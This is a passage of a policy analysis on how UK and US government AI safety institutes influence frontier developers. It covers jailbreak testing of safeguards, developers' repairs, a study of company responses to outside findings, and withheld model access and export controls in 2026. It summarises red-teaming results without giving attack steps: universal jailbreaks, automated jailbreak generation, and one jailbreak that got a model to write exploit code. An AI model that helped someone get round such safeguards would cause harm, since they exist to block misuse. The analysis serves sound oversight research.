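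The time testers need to defeat a safeguard is a better measure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two unnamed systems released six months apart. An expert used a publicly known weakness to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the older system in 10 minutes. Doing the same on the newer system required a new attack and took over seven hours, about 40 times as long.

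The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presented this as a 40-fold improvement "between model generations". That overstates the progress, because the figure comes from one pair of systems in one of the most heavily defended areas of misuse. The UK AI Security Institute found that basic, publicly available attacks still worked on some very recent systems. Safeguards against other kinds of misuse were often much weaker too. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, institute researcher Davies (2025) put the difference at five hours for biological misuse versus 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and these attacks extracted answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

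More capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The institute concluded that a safeguard's strength depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into it. This is encouraging for the institutes, since outsiders can press a company to make more effort. But it also makes the institutes' contribution hard to isolate, because the companies were adding new safety training and real-time monitoring over the same period.

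The hours an expert needs to break a safeguard may also become a poor measure of its security. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a computer can do most of the searching, an attacker might spend very little of their own time breaking a safeguard that would take an expert seven hours.

### Why repairs are easier to see than new threshold calls

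CAISI's attack on ChatGPT agent worked about half the time, so OpenAI could run it, change the product and run it again. If the change had done nothing, the attack would have failed ten times in a row only about 0.1% of the time. Nobody had to agree on how dangerous the agent was to check the repair. By contrast, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on UK AISI's hardest cyber range, but people could still dispute whether the range counted as "hardened" under OpenAI's Critical threshold. A successful retest, however, shows only that one attack no longer works.

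Repairing safeguards is also less burdensome for developers than reassessing whether a model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI took a day to fix the two flaws CAISI found. It took 26 days to declare GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity after first suspecting that it might be, and it restricted its own work on the model in the meantime. A repaired model keeps its rating and usually its release date. Anthropic's redesign presumably took more work than a patch, but it also did not change the company's judgments about which thresholds its models had reached.

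Developers also have more reason to publicise a repair than a decision that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Announcing a repair lets a company tell customers that its product is now safer and that government experts helped, while announcing a threshold decision means telling them that the model is more dangerous than the last one. Published repairs are therefore a biased sample. A developer is unlikely to write about a flaw it decided not to fix, and an institute has good reason to keep quiet about it too, since publicity could help attackers.

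Even so, the evidence of government influence is much stronger for safeguards than for decisions about capability thresholds, because OpenAI and Anthropic both said that specific government findings led them to change specific safeguards.

### Do repairs affect thresholds indirectly?

A developer can release a model that is above a capability threshold if its safeguards are good enough. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant System Card*, GPT-5.5 Instant was the first Instant model the company treated as High in both cybersecurity and biology, and the company released it with "appropriate safeguards". An institute could therefore delay a release by showing that the safeguards were too weak, or make one possible by helping to strengthen them, without questioning the model's rating.

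There is little sign that institutes have held up releases in this way. By December 2025 UK AISI had defeated the safeguards of every system it had tested, and developers kept releasing models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 although UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round and expected more. OpenAI evidently did not require safeguards to make universal jailbreaks impossible. In the OpenAI card, the company said it aimed to make malicious use at scale harder while still allowing everyday security work.

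That aim is defensible, since the UK AI Security Institute argues that safeguards can't prevent all misuse but can delay it long enough for society to prepare. But OpenAI's aim includes no number, so a tester who breaks the safeguards in six hours can't prove that the safeguards have fallen short. If a developer promised not to release a High model until its safeguards had withstood 40 hours of expert attack, an institute's result could block a release. The developer would have to keep raising the figure as attacks became more automated. AISI has done some of the groundwork, including an example safety case for safeguards, published in May 2025. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, and it would give testers specific claims to attack.

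More plausibly, repairs make developers more willing to declare that a model has reached a threshold. In the earlier invented example, declaring this cost $20 million and ignoring a confidential finding had an expected cost of $8 million, so the developer ignored the finding. Suppose earlier work with an institute had already given the developer most of the safeguards it needed, so that declaring cost only $5 million. The developer would then declare the threshold reached, even though the institute's evidence about the model was the same.

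Safeguards carry over from one product to the next. OpenAI said that its protections for agents drew on lessons from its work against biological misuse, which included UK AISI's testing. This may help explain why OpenAI has been willing to treat one model after another as High before it had proof. That is a guess about motives, and OpenAI has not given it as a reason.

Safeguard testing can also produce evidence about capability. Anthropic gave government testers models with no safeguards, partly so that they could score harmful answers precisely and benchmark what the models could do. Testers trying to break a classifier might therefore find that the model behind it was more dangerous than Anthropic thought.

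Repairing safeguards may also increase the number of very capable models in public use, because a developer that trusts its safeguards can release a model it would otherwise have held back. Anyone who later finds a new jailbreak could then gain access to a more capable model than they would have without the repairs.

Timing affects how much protection a repair gives. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out that a later review can still find problems, but that UK AISI misses the period before launch when Anthropic could change the safeguards. A company that runs a model on its own computers can still repair it after launch, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent, although attackers may use the flaw first. A company that publishes a model's weights can't patch the copies others have downloaded. The threshold decision matters more for those models, because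 the developer has to decide, before it gives up control of the safeguards, whether the capability is too dangerous.

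## How often companies publicly respond to outside findings

OpenAI and Anthropic chose which repairs to publicise, so their accounts can't show how often companies act on outside findings. To estimate that, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler started with the findings and looked for a response to each one. They found no adequate public response to 86% of the serious findings, according to *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026. That figure covers findings by academics and private evaluators as well as government institutes, and it depends on what companies chose to disclose.

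### From 449 reports to 25 responses

Casper's team collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The team extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, or about 2.5 per report.

They then narrowed these down to adverse, empirical findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and pointed to a possible safety hazard of a kind that developers' own public frameworks recognise. Only 211 findings qualified, and 179 of those also met criteria the team had set in advance for significant risk.

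For each of the 179, the team looked for a specific and proportionate response, which they defined as a specific mitigation (such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction) that the company had publicly documented "with explicit attribution". A promise to investigate would presumably not count, nor would a fix for which the company credited nobody.

| What the team counted | Number | Share |
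|---|---|---|
| Distinct findings | 1,120 | |
| Adverse findings it could track | 211 | 18.8% of all findings |
| Findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 | 84.8% of the 211 |
| Significant findings without a documented response | 154 | 86.0% of the 179 |
| Significant findings with a documented response | 25 | 14.0% of the 179 |
| Findings with documented policy uptake | 40 | 19.0% of the 211 |
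| Cases of binding action | 1 | 0.5% of the 211 |

Using developers' frameworks to define hazards was sensible because it makes the findings harder for companies to dismiss as trivial. But one company's framework may leave out a danger that another's includes. A finding about a Claude model's hacking ability might therefore have qualified even though Anthropic had no formal threshold for hacking when it announced Claude Mythos Preview.

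The definition of a response suits repairs better than decisions about whether a model has reached a threshold. If a developer moved a model up to High because of an outside test, the change would probably count only if the developer credited the tester and added a safeguard. The first round of filtering also removed 909 findings, including any reassuring ones. If an institute confirmed a developer's view that its model fell short of a threshold, it would have had some influence, but the count would not include it. The 25 responses may not include any changed threshold decisions.

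### The one binding case

The team also recorded policy uptake for 40 of the 211 findings, which presumably means that policymakers made some documented use of them. Only one case involved binding action, and the study's abstract does not name it.

One candidate is the US government's intervention over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, the government shut down access to the model within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak that worked only for a narrow range of cyber requests. The date falls within the study's window, and the Commerce Department had issued a directive, not just a request. But this is a guess, and another regulator's order against a different company might fit equally well. If the guess is right, the order came from the department that oversees CAISI, and CAISI's own part in it is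 unclear.

### What the figure says about government institutes

The abstract gives no separate response rate for government institutes, and the overall rate of 25 responses to 179 significant findings is compatible with almost any rate for them. In a hypothetical case where the institutes produced 20 of the findings and companies responded to 10 of those, the response rate would be 50% for the institutes and about 9% (15 of 159) for everyone else. The overall rate is also consistent with companies having responded to none of the institutes' findings.

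The institutes probably account for few of the trackable findings about American developers. UK AISI published no report on an individual model's dangerous capabilities between late 2024 and April 2026. It did report that it could break the safeguards of every system it had tested, but it didn't name the systems, so Casper's team couldn't have traced the finding to a company. CAISI's public reports are mostly about Chinese models. If the team included those reports, they probably lowered the response rate, since DeepSeek has no agreement with CAISI and little reason to respond publicly.

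The study may also omit the best examples of companies responding to the institutes. OpenAI's fixes for the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT agent would easily meet the study's definition of a response, but OpenAI published the details itself, so a search of evaluators' reports could miss them.

The institutes can also contact developers directly, which many other researchers cannot. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, wrote that many researchers never report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer when the flaw affects several. They blamed weak legal protection and the lack of any system for passing findings on. AI Frontiers similarly complains that outsiders often have no way to report jailbreaks. Some of the 154 findings may therefore have gone unanswered because nobody told the company about them.

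An experiment from February 2024 suggests that the ordinary reporting channels were poor. A researcher reviewed the reporting processes of companies that had made voluntary commitments to the British or American government, sent them test reports, and published the results in *How are voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Google and Nvidia got perfect scores, but most companies did badly. A company could have reached the top five just by listing an email address and answering queries. Companies may have improved since, but the test checked directly whether anyone replied.

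### Why companies may respond more often than the study suggests

The 86% figure may include flaws that companies fixed without telling anyone. This is less of a concern here than it would be for confidential tests, because the evaluators had already published these findings and a company that had fixed the problem would usually have wanted to say so. For companies to have acted on most of the 179 findings, they would have had to act silently on at least 65 of the 154 that received no public response, or 42%. That is possible, particularly if they fixed old flaws as part of a new model, but it seems unlikely.

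More responses probably go uncounted because companies don't explicitly attribute them to outside findings than because companies keep them secret. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or provide additional evidence for them. If OpenAI's staff and an outside tester both found the same weakness, the company might credit only its staff, and the outside finding would then count as unanswered. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), system cards frequently mention outside evaluators without naming them or giving much detail of their methods, and the quality of public reporting on audits has declined by some analyses.

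Companies also fix flaws before anyone publishes a finding. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before a release decision. If a developer fixes a flaw during that cycle, the evaluator may never publish it as an adverse finding. This matters most for testers with early access, such as the institutes.

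Some findings may not have deserved a mitigation. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026), which Casper co-wrote, points out that outside evaluators often get limited access and information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test setting. A developer with better evidence of its own could reasonably decide to change nothing. Under the study's definition, even a detailed public explanation of that decision would not count as a response, because it isn't a mitigation.

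Companies also had little time to respond to the newest findings. A company that learned of a problem in August 2026 had less than four months to fix it and publish an account before the study appeared. UK AISI published its report on GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks in late September, too late for the study.

The study also couldn't capture what developers do to prepare for a test. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says the institute's evaluations can't certify a system as safe but can encourage developers to make their best efforts. If a developer strengthened a classifier the month before a UK AISI test, there might be no adverse finding for the developer to respond to.

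### Why they may respond less often

Some of the findings that companies most wanted to ignore may never have become public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which looks at placing evaluators inside AI companies, warns that exit clauses in reporting terms let a developer block publication of adverse findings, so the public learns only that a review took place. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of a non-profit's scorecard of AI companies, also records company review, redactions and non-disclosure agreements that limit what evaluators can publish. If companies ignored many of the findings they suppressed, their response rate across all findings would be lower than 14%.

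Not all evaluators work under such terms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval. METR noted that the report still left out some supporting context without marking each omission. Under terms agreed with Apollo Research in November 2026, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Terms like these were introduced too late to improve this count, but would make a future one more reliable.

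The 25 documented responses may also overstate what companies achieved. A response counts if the company documented a mitigation, even if it didn't prove that the mitigation worked or let the original tester retest the system. A company might credit an outside evaluator for a fix it had already planned.

The true response rate is probably higher than 14%, mainly because the attribution rule is strict. It is probably higher still for UK AISI and CAISI, which can raise problems with the developer directly. Neither judgment can be properly tested with public evidence, because nobody knows how many problems were fixed silently or how many findings were suppressed.

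Most of these objections don't undermine the conclusion Casper's team drew, which was that there is "limited public evidence" that developers consistently respond to outside findings in ways that others can attribute and verify. They did not claim that companies had ignored all 154 findings. They also compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. If companies had to state what they had done about each finding, outsiders would no longer have to guess whether a company that said nothing had acted.

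The result also weakens an argument for letting institutes publish. In the earlier invented example, the threat of exposure was enough to make a developer declare a threshold reached. All the findings in the study were public, yet companies did not visibly respond to most of them. Companies may therefore often be able to ignore a published finding with very little consequence. A government institute's finding might be harder to ignore than an academic's, because officials and journalists would give it more attention, but the study's overall figures can't show whether it is.

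### Counts of promises and of testing

Other systematic counts mostly measure what companies promised or how much outside testing they allowed. When the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* came out, the Seoul commitments had twenty signatories, but only twelve companies had published a safety policy. At least eight signatories had therefore not published the policy they promised, which was the easiest of their commitments to check.

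SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, assessed twelve such policies against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Anthropic's policy scored 90% for its commitment to share evaluation results with the public, governments and others. It scored only 50% for third-party replication of evaluations, because Anthropic promised to publish materials but did not require anyone to repeat the tests. The scores measure written commitments, so a company could score well and still ignore every outside finding it received.

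*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them. It classed 68% as internal, leaving about 166 from outside, or roughly two per card. The same few outside evaluators appeared in different developers' cards, and some received funding from developers they helped to evaluate. UK AISI and CAISI are publicly funded, which gives them some protection from that conflict of interest.

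In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* graded companies in six areas, including risk assessment and safety frameworks, and judged that the frameworks had little force. Its survey asked companies six questions about outside testing before release, but the November 2025 material shows that the answers can be hard to use. Outside testers gave Google DeepMind their analyses and raw data, and the company's own experts then rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports, so the company could decide how serious a finding was before anyone else read about it. xAI said it had commissioned outside tests but didn't name the testers, so nobody outside the company can check what they found or whether xAI acted on it.

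## What happened when access was late or withheld

Cases in which an institute received a model late, or never received it, give some indication of what a developer would decide without the institute's tests, which counts of published findings can't show. If the tests matter, developers should sometimes rate a model differently, or change its release date, when the tests are missing. UK AISI did not test Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro before its launch in 2025 or Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its launch in 2026, and both companies released their models anyway. It is much harder to tell whether the lack of tests changed either company's judgment about whether its model had reached a capability threshold.

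### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing an account of its safety tests. It published a short model card about three weeks later. A Google spokesperson eventually told TIME magazine that UK AISI had received the model only after its release.

In late August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping those commitments and that UK AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. The outside testing did take place, but only after release, so it couldn't have informed the decision to release the model.

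The parliamentarians had a stronger case on disclosure than on timing. At Seoul, companies agreed to explain what part governments play in assessing their models, and Google at first explained nothing. The companies did not promise a government test before every launch. Google argued in April that the release was only experimental, which is a weak excuse for a model the public could already use.

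Google judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which UK AISI received late, had reached the company's alert threshold for cyberattacks but no critical capability level. In November it reached the same conclusion about Gemini 3 Pro, which UK AISI had received before release. This is only weak evidence that early access made no difference, because Gemini 3 Pro was more capable and UK AISI might have found something reassuring about it that kept the rating down.

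The letter may have affected access more than thresholds. Google gave UK AISI early access to its next major model, and in December it signed the memorandum promising priority access. But Google had other reasons to want a good relationship with the British government, and the timing doesn't prove that the letter mattered.

Other tests may have been late or missed without outsiders noticing. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI the same early access that Google had given it to Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Outsiders therefore usually learn that the institute missed a model only if a company or journalist reveals it.

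### Claude Mythos 5.1 stays in the United States

In the spring of 2026, UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that on 16 June a minister told the House of Lords the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to "both Mythos and Fable before they were released". This early access makes it more likely that Anthropic had some private findings from the institute before it decided in June that neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2, though the minister didn't say what the institute had tested.

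Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners only, and UK AISI wasn't among them. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations did get access and that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. The claim about all developers is too broad if Google's account of Gemini 2.5 Pro is right. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* makes the narrower claim that UK AISI had never before been left out of testing an Anthropic model.

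Henry de Zoete, by then the director of UK AISI, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic had told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had the model. De Zoete added that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, such as GPT-6 Astra. The opposition Liberal Democrats raised the matter with the prime minister in the Commons, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

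Anthropic did not publicly explain why it had left out the British testers. Its launch announcement said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad, according to Enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting. This suggests the US government had a say in who received the model. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also did not get Mythos 5.1, though it had begun testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks.

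Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy institute, expected more models to be withheld because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He wrote that any British strategy that relied on UK AISI beyond the next two years was "unserious". TNW pointed out that one withheld model might be an exception, and that the test would be whether the institute received the next one.

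UK AISI's absence probably mattered less for Anthropic's formal thresholds than for its safeguards. All of the institute's published capability tests of Mythos models concerned hacking, and Anthropic's framework had no formal hacking threshold when it announced Mythos Preview. A hacking test of the new model by the institute might have changed which partners Anthropic gave access to, or how closely it monitored them.

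Anthropic's June judgment on whether Mythos 5 met the CB-2 threshold was already fairly close, so a modest improvement could have pushed the next version over it. British weapons specialists could have given a second opinion on whether it had, but without access they could contribute only through what they had told Anthropic about earlier models.

### The White House asks for first review

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates the White House's cybersecurity policy. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, summarised the report and called it the institute's second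 blow in a month.

A senior American official told Politico that officials wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official justified the request by saying, "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

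The official's description of the policy is hard to reconcile with OpenAI letting UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. American agencies might have reviewed Astra first, or the policy might have been newer or looser than the official suggested. Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request by withholding Mythos 5.1, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. But nobody has published the request or said when officials made it, so Anthropic might have decided to withhold the model before the request, or for other reasons.

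It also isn't certain that UK AISI missed the three models released on 22 September. The British government insisted that the institute was still working closely with both companies, and ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. If the institute did miss them, it could still have used the public versions, though probably not the special versions that developers supply to testers.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration. The next day Narayan announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

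Argon is poor evidence that the companies named in the request had resumed cooperation, because reports of the request named OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. Google had also already announced Argon on 30 September. UK AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra in November is better evidence, because OpenAI provided that model before its release, but the test doesn't show whether Anthropic had also resumed cooperation.

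Narayan was confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Why "17 days" may be too short

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days. That is exactly the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports they linked to. The figure therefore measures how long the public knew about the request, which may be quite different from how long the request was in force.

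| Starting point | End point | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Politico reports the request, 24 September | Telegraph reports the reversal, 11 October | 17 days |
| Release of Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, 22 September | Telegraph reports the reversal, 11 October | 19 days |
| Release of Mythos 5.1 without a UK AISI test, 1 September | Telegraph reports the reversal, 11 October | 40 days |
| Release of Mythos 5.1 without a UK AISI test, 1 September | Narayan confirms tests of the latest models, 12 October | 41 days |

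The gap may have been longer than 41 days for Anthropic's models. A pre-release test of Mythos 5.1 would have started before 1 September, so the institute had already lost testing time when the model appeared. The gap for OpenAI's models was probably shorter, because UK AISI was still working on GPT-6 Astra around the start of September. The administration could also have dropped its request some days before the Telegraph heard about it.

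A short delay can make an institute miss an entire round of testing. UK AISI had only four days with GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a 17-day delay could easily cover the whole period in which a developer wants outside advice on a new model.

### What Claude Opus 5.5 can and can't show

Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, its threshold for serious help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2. A natural comparison is with Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, before the reported request. If UK AISI had early access to Opus 5 but not to Opus 5.5, its absence might seem to explain any difference between Anthropic's decisions on the two models.

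A single comparison of Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 can't isolate the effect of UK AISI's testing on Anthropic's ratings. Opus 5.5 is newer and more capable, so Anthropic might have rated it higher whoever had tested it. Identical ratings could mean that UK AISI's tests of Opus 5 made no difference, or that Anthropic learned from them and applied the lesson to Opus 5.5 by itself. In the second case, UK AISI would have influenced the Opus 5.5 rating, but the comparison wouldn't show it.

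The White House asked for its own review first, so CAISI or another agency may have tested Opus 5.5 while UK AISI waited. The comparison would then be between one government tester and two, a much smaller change than losing government testing altogether. The change could still matter because UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, according to Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. He called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent".

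UK AISI's absence matters more for CB-2 than for CB-1, because Anthropic had already applied the CB-1 rating. The absence is a good reason to be less confident that Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2, but it is not evidence that Anthropic decided wrongly.

The small number of cases makes these problems worse. Suppose an institute's tests change one threshold call in ten, which would be a large influence for a body without legal powers. If the institute misses one model, there is a 90% chance that the call on that model is the same as it would have been with testing. The institute would have to miss 29 models before the chance that at least one call came out differently reached 95%.

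A late test would be more informative than a missing one. If UK AISI tested Opus 5.5 after the reversal and got it past a barrier that Anthropic's staff thought it couldn't pass, and Anthropic then moved the model up to CB-2, the order of events would show how the delay had affected the rating. Both ratings would be for the same model, so nobody could attribute the change to a more capable successor.

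Google, Anthropic and OpenAI launched models that UK AISI had not tested, or may not have tested, beforehand, and none of them is known to have waited for the institute. Developers evidently consider UK AISI's tests useful but don't require them before a launch.

### Who took Claude Fable 5 offline

American officials have stopped a release using powers that neither institute has. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as the public version of Mythos 5, with safeguards intended to block dangerous hacking requests. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to stop giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, unless it obtained a licence.

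Lutnick relied on a statutory power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies essential to national security. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that an export-control expert told Reuters the department had never used that power before. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic didn't comply.

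The order did not require Anthropic to cut off American customers. But the company could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that the ban also covered cyber defenders working for America's partners. As worded, the ban would have covered UK AISI's British staff too, so the institute may already have lost access to these models three months before the White House's request.

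Lawyers could have contested the order. Customers use Anthropic's models remotely, on computers the company controls, and export-control experts told Reuters that the regulations don't cover remote access. But Anthropic complied the same day, so the threat of penalties worked whether or not the department had the authority it claimed.

News agencies that saw Lutnick's letter described his reasons differently. Reuters reported that he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models. Bloomberg reported that he cited laws about that kind of use but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

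Anthropic said in its *Statement on US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had cited national security authorities. The company believed officials had acted because of a jailbreak, in which Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

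The administration blamed Anthropic's behaviour as well as the flaw. A senior official said the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). If so, the export control order was partly a judgment about whether officials could rely on the company to respond, which no test of the model could have settled.

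Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations in late June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. That was 18 days after the order, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Customers began to regain access on 1 July.

### Did CAISI's tests play a part?

CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, but the public evidence suggests that CAISI's tests did not prompt it. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters, without naming CAISI, that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If CAISI ran that test, the department restricted the model three days after a release that its own testers had helped to clear.

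CAISI's role in ending the suspension is better documented. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CyberScoop also reported that CAISI had stress-tested the new safeguards, again relying on Anthropic's account.

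According to Anthropic, the government's testers thought highly even of the safeguards in place when Lutnick issued his order. Either he acted without their advice, or he gave more weight to something else, such as the risk of foreign military use or his distrust of the company. Anthropic had an interest in reporting CAISI's praise for the old safeguards, and CAISI's report isn't public.

Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. CAISI's tests were very probably part of that analysis. If so, they would count as a stated input to the government's decision to lift its controls. But nothing suggests they changed a threshold call, since the dispute was about hacking, not CB-2.

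The suspension may have strengthened CAISI's position. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that Anthropic promised to give the government pre-release access to models and safeguards for evaluation, share information about jailbreaks and misuse, and put resources into joint research. Lutnick wrote that the company had also agreed to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing future models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

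According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, Commerce kept the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Anthropic's cooperation with CAISI is still formally voluntary, but the company now knows that CAISI's parent department might use that power. A worrying CAISI finding about Anthropic's next model could therefore influence the company more than the same finding would have in May. Anthropic might respond by adding safeguards or delaying the release, without changing the model's rating.

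Later in June, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners. The administration didn't need a formal order this time, as OpenAI seems to have taken the earlier one as a warning. Sam Altman objected to "the idea of the government picking the customers" but accepted that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea". The delay didn't change the model's High rating in cybersecurity.

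### The Pentagon's pressure and CAISI's lost director

The Pentagon had pressed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions on using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and in March 2026 it designated the company a supply-chain risk for refusing. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian", and two lawsuits were still unresolved in May, according to Tom's Hardware. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also set out a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's tools in government.

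The Pentagon punished Anthropic for restricting what customers could do, and three months later Commerce suspended Anthropic's models because the restrictions were too easy to evade. These demands are compatible, since a government might want few limits on its own use and tight limits on everyone else's. But they make it risky to assume that all pressure from the US government is pressure for safety. Declaring more thresholds reached would not alone have satisfied officials in both departments.

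The designation had no clear connection to CAISI's work. Anthropic was renegotiating its testing agreement with the center during the same months and was still a partner when CAISI announced the new agreements in May. The company may have cooperated more readily because it needed at least one good relationship in Washington. It had also been working with the American institute since 2024, long before the dispute.

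The dispute reached CAISI itself when the administration pushed out the center's director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic equity to take the job. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic.

Some caution was defensible about a director who had recently worked for two of the companies he would be testing. But he had given up his equity, and other people with the technical skill to run the center are likely to have similar histories. The remaining staff also learned from his removal that the White House was watching how close they were to Anthropic. Testers might hesitate to say strongly that an Anthropic model was safer than officials feared, and would have less to worry about when reporting bad news about the company.

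CAISI reportedly praised Fable 5's safeguards less than three months after Burns left, which is some evidence against that fear. But by then the department was preparing to lift its controls, and a favourable test helped to justify that decision. A finding that embarrassed both the administration and the developer would be better evidence of the center's independence.

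## What developers and officials say, and the powers now proposed

In September 2026, when UK AISI reportedly lost early access to new American models, British ministers had no law they could use to get it back. On 13 October the developers told a committee of MPs what they would do if British officials warned them that a model was dangerous. Their answers are weaker evidence than their past actions, because they show only what the developers intend, or want lawmakers to think they intend.

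### Promises with conditions

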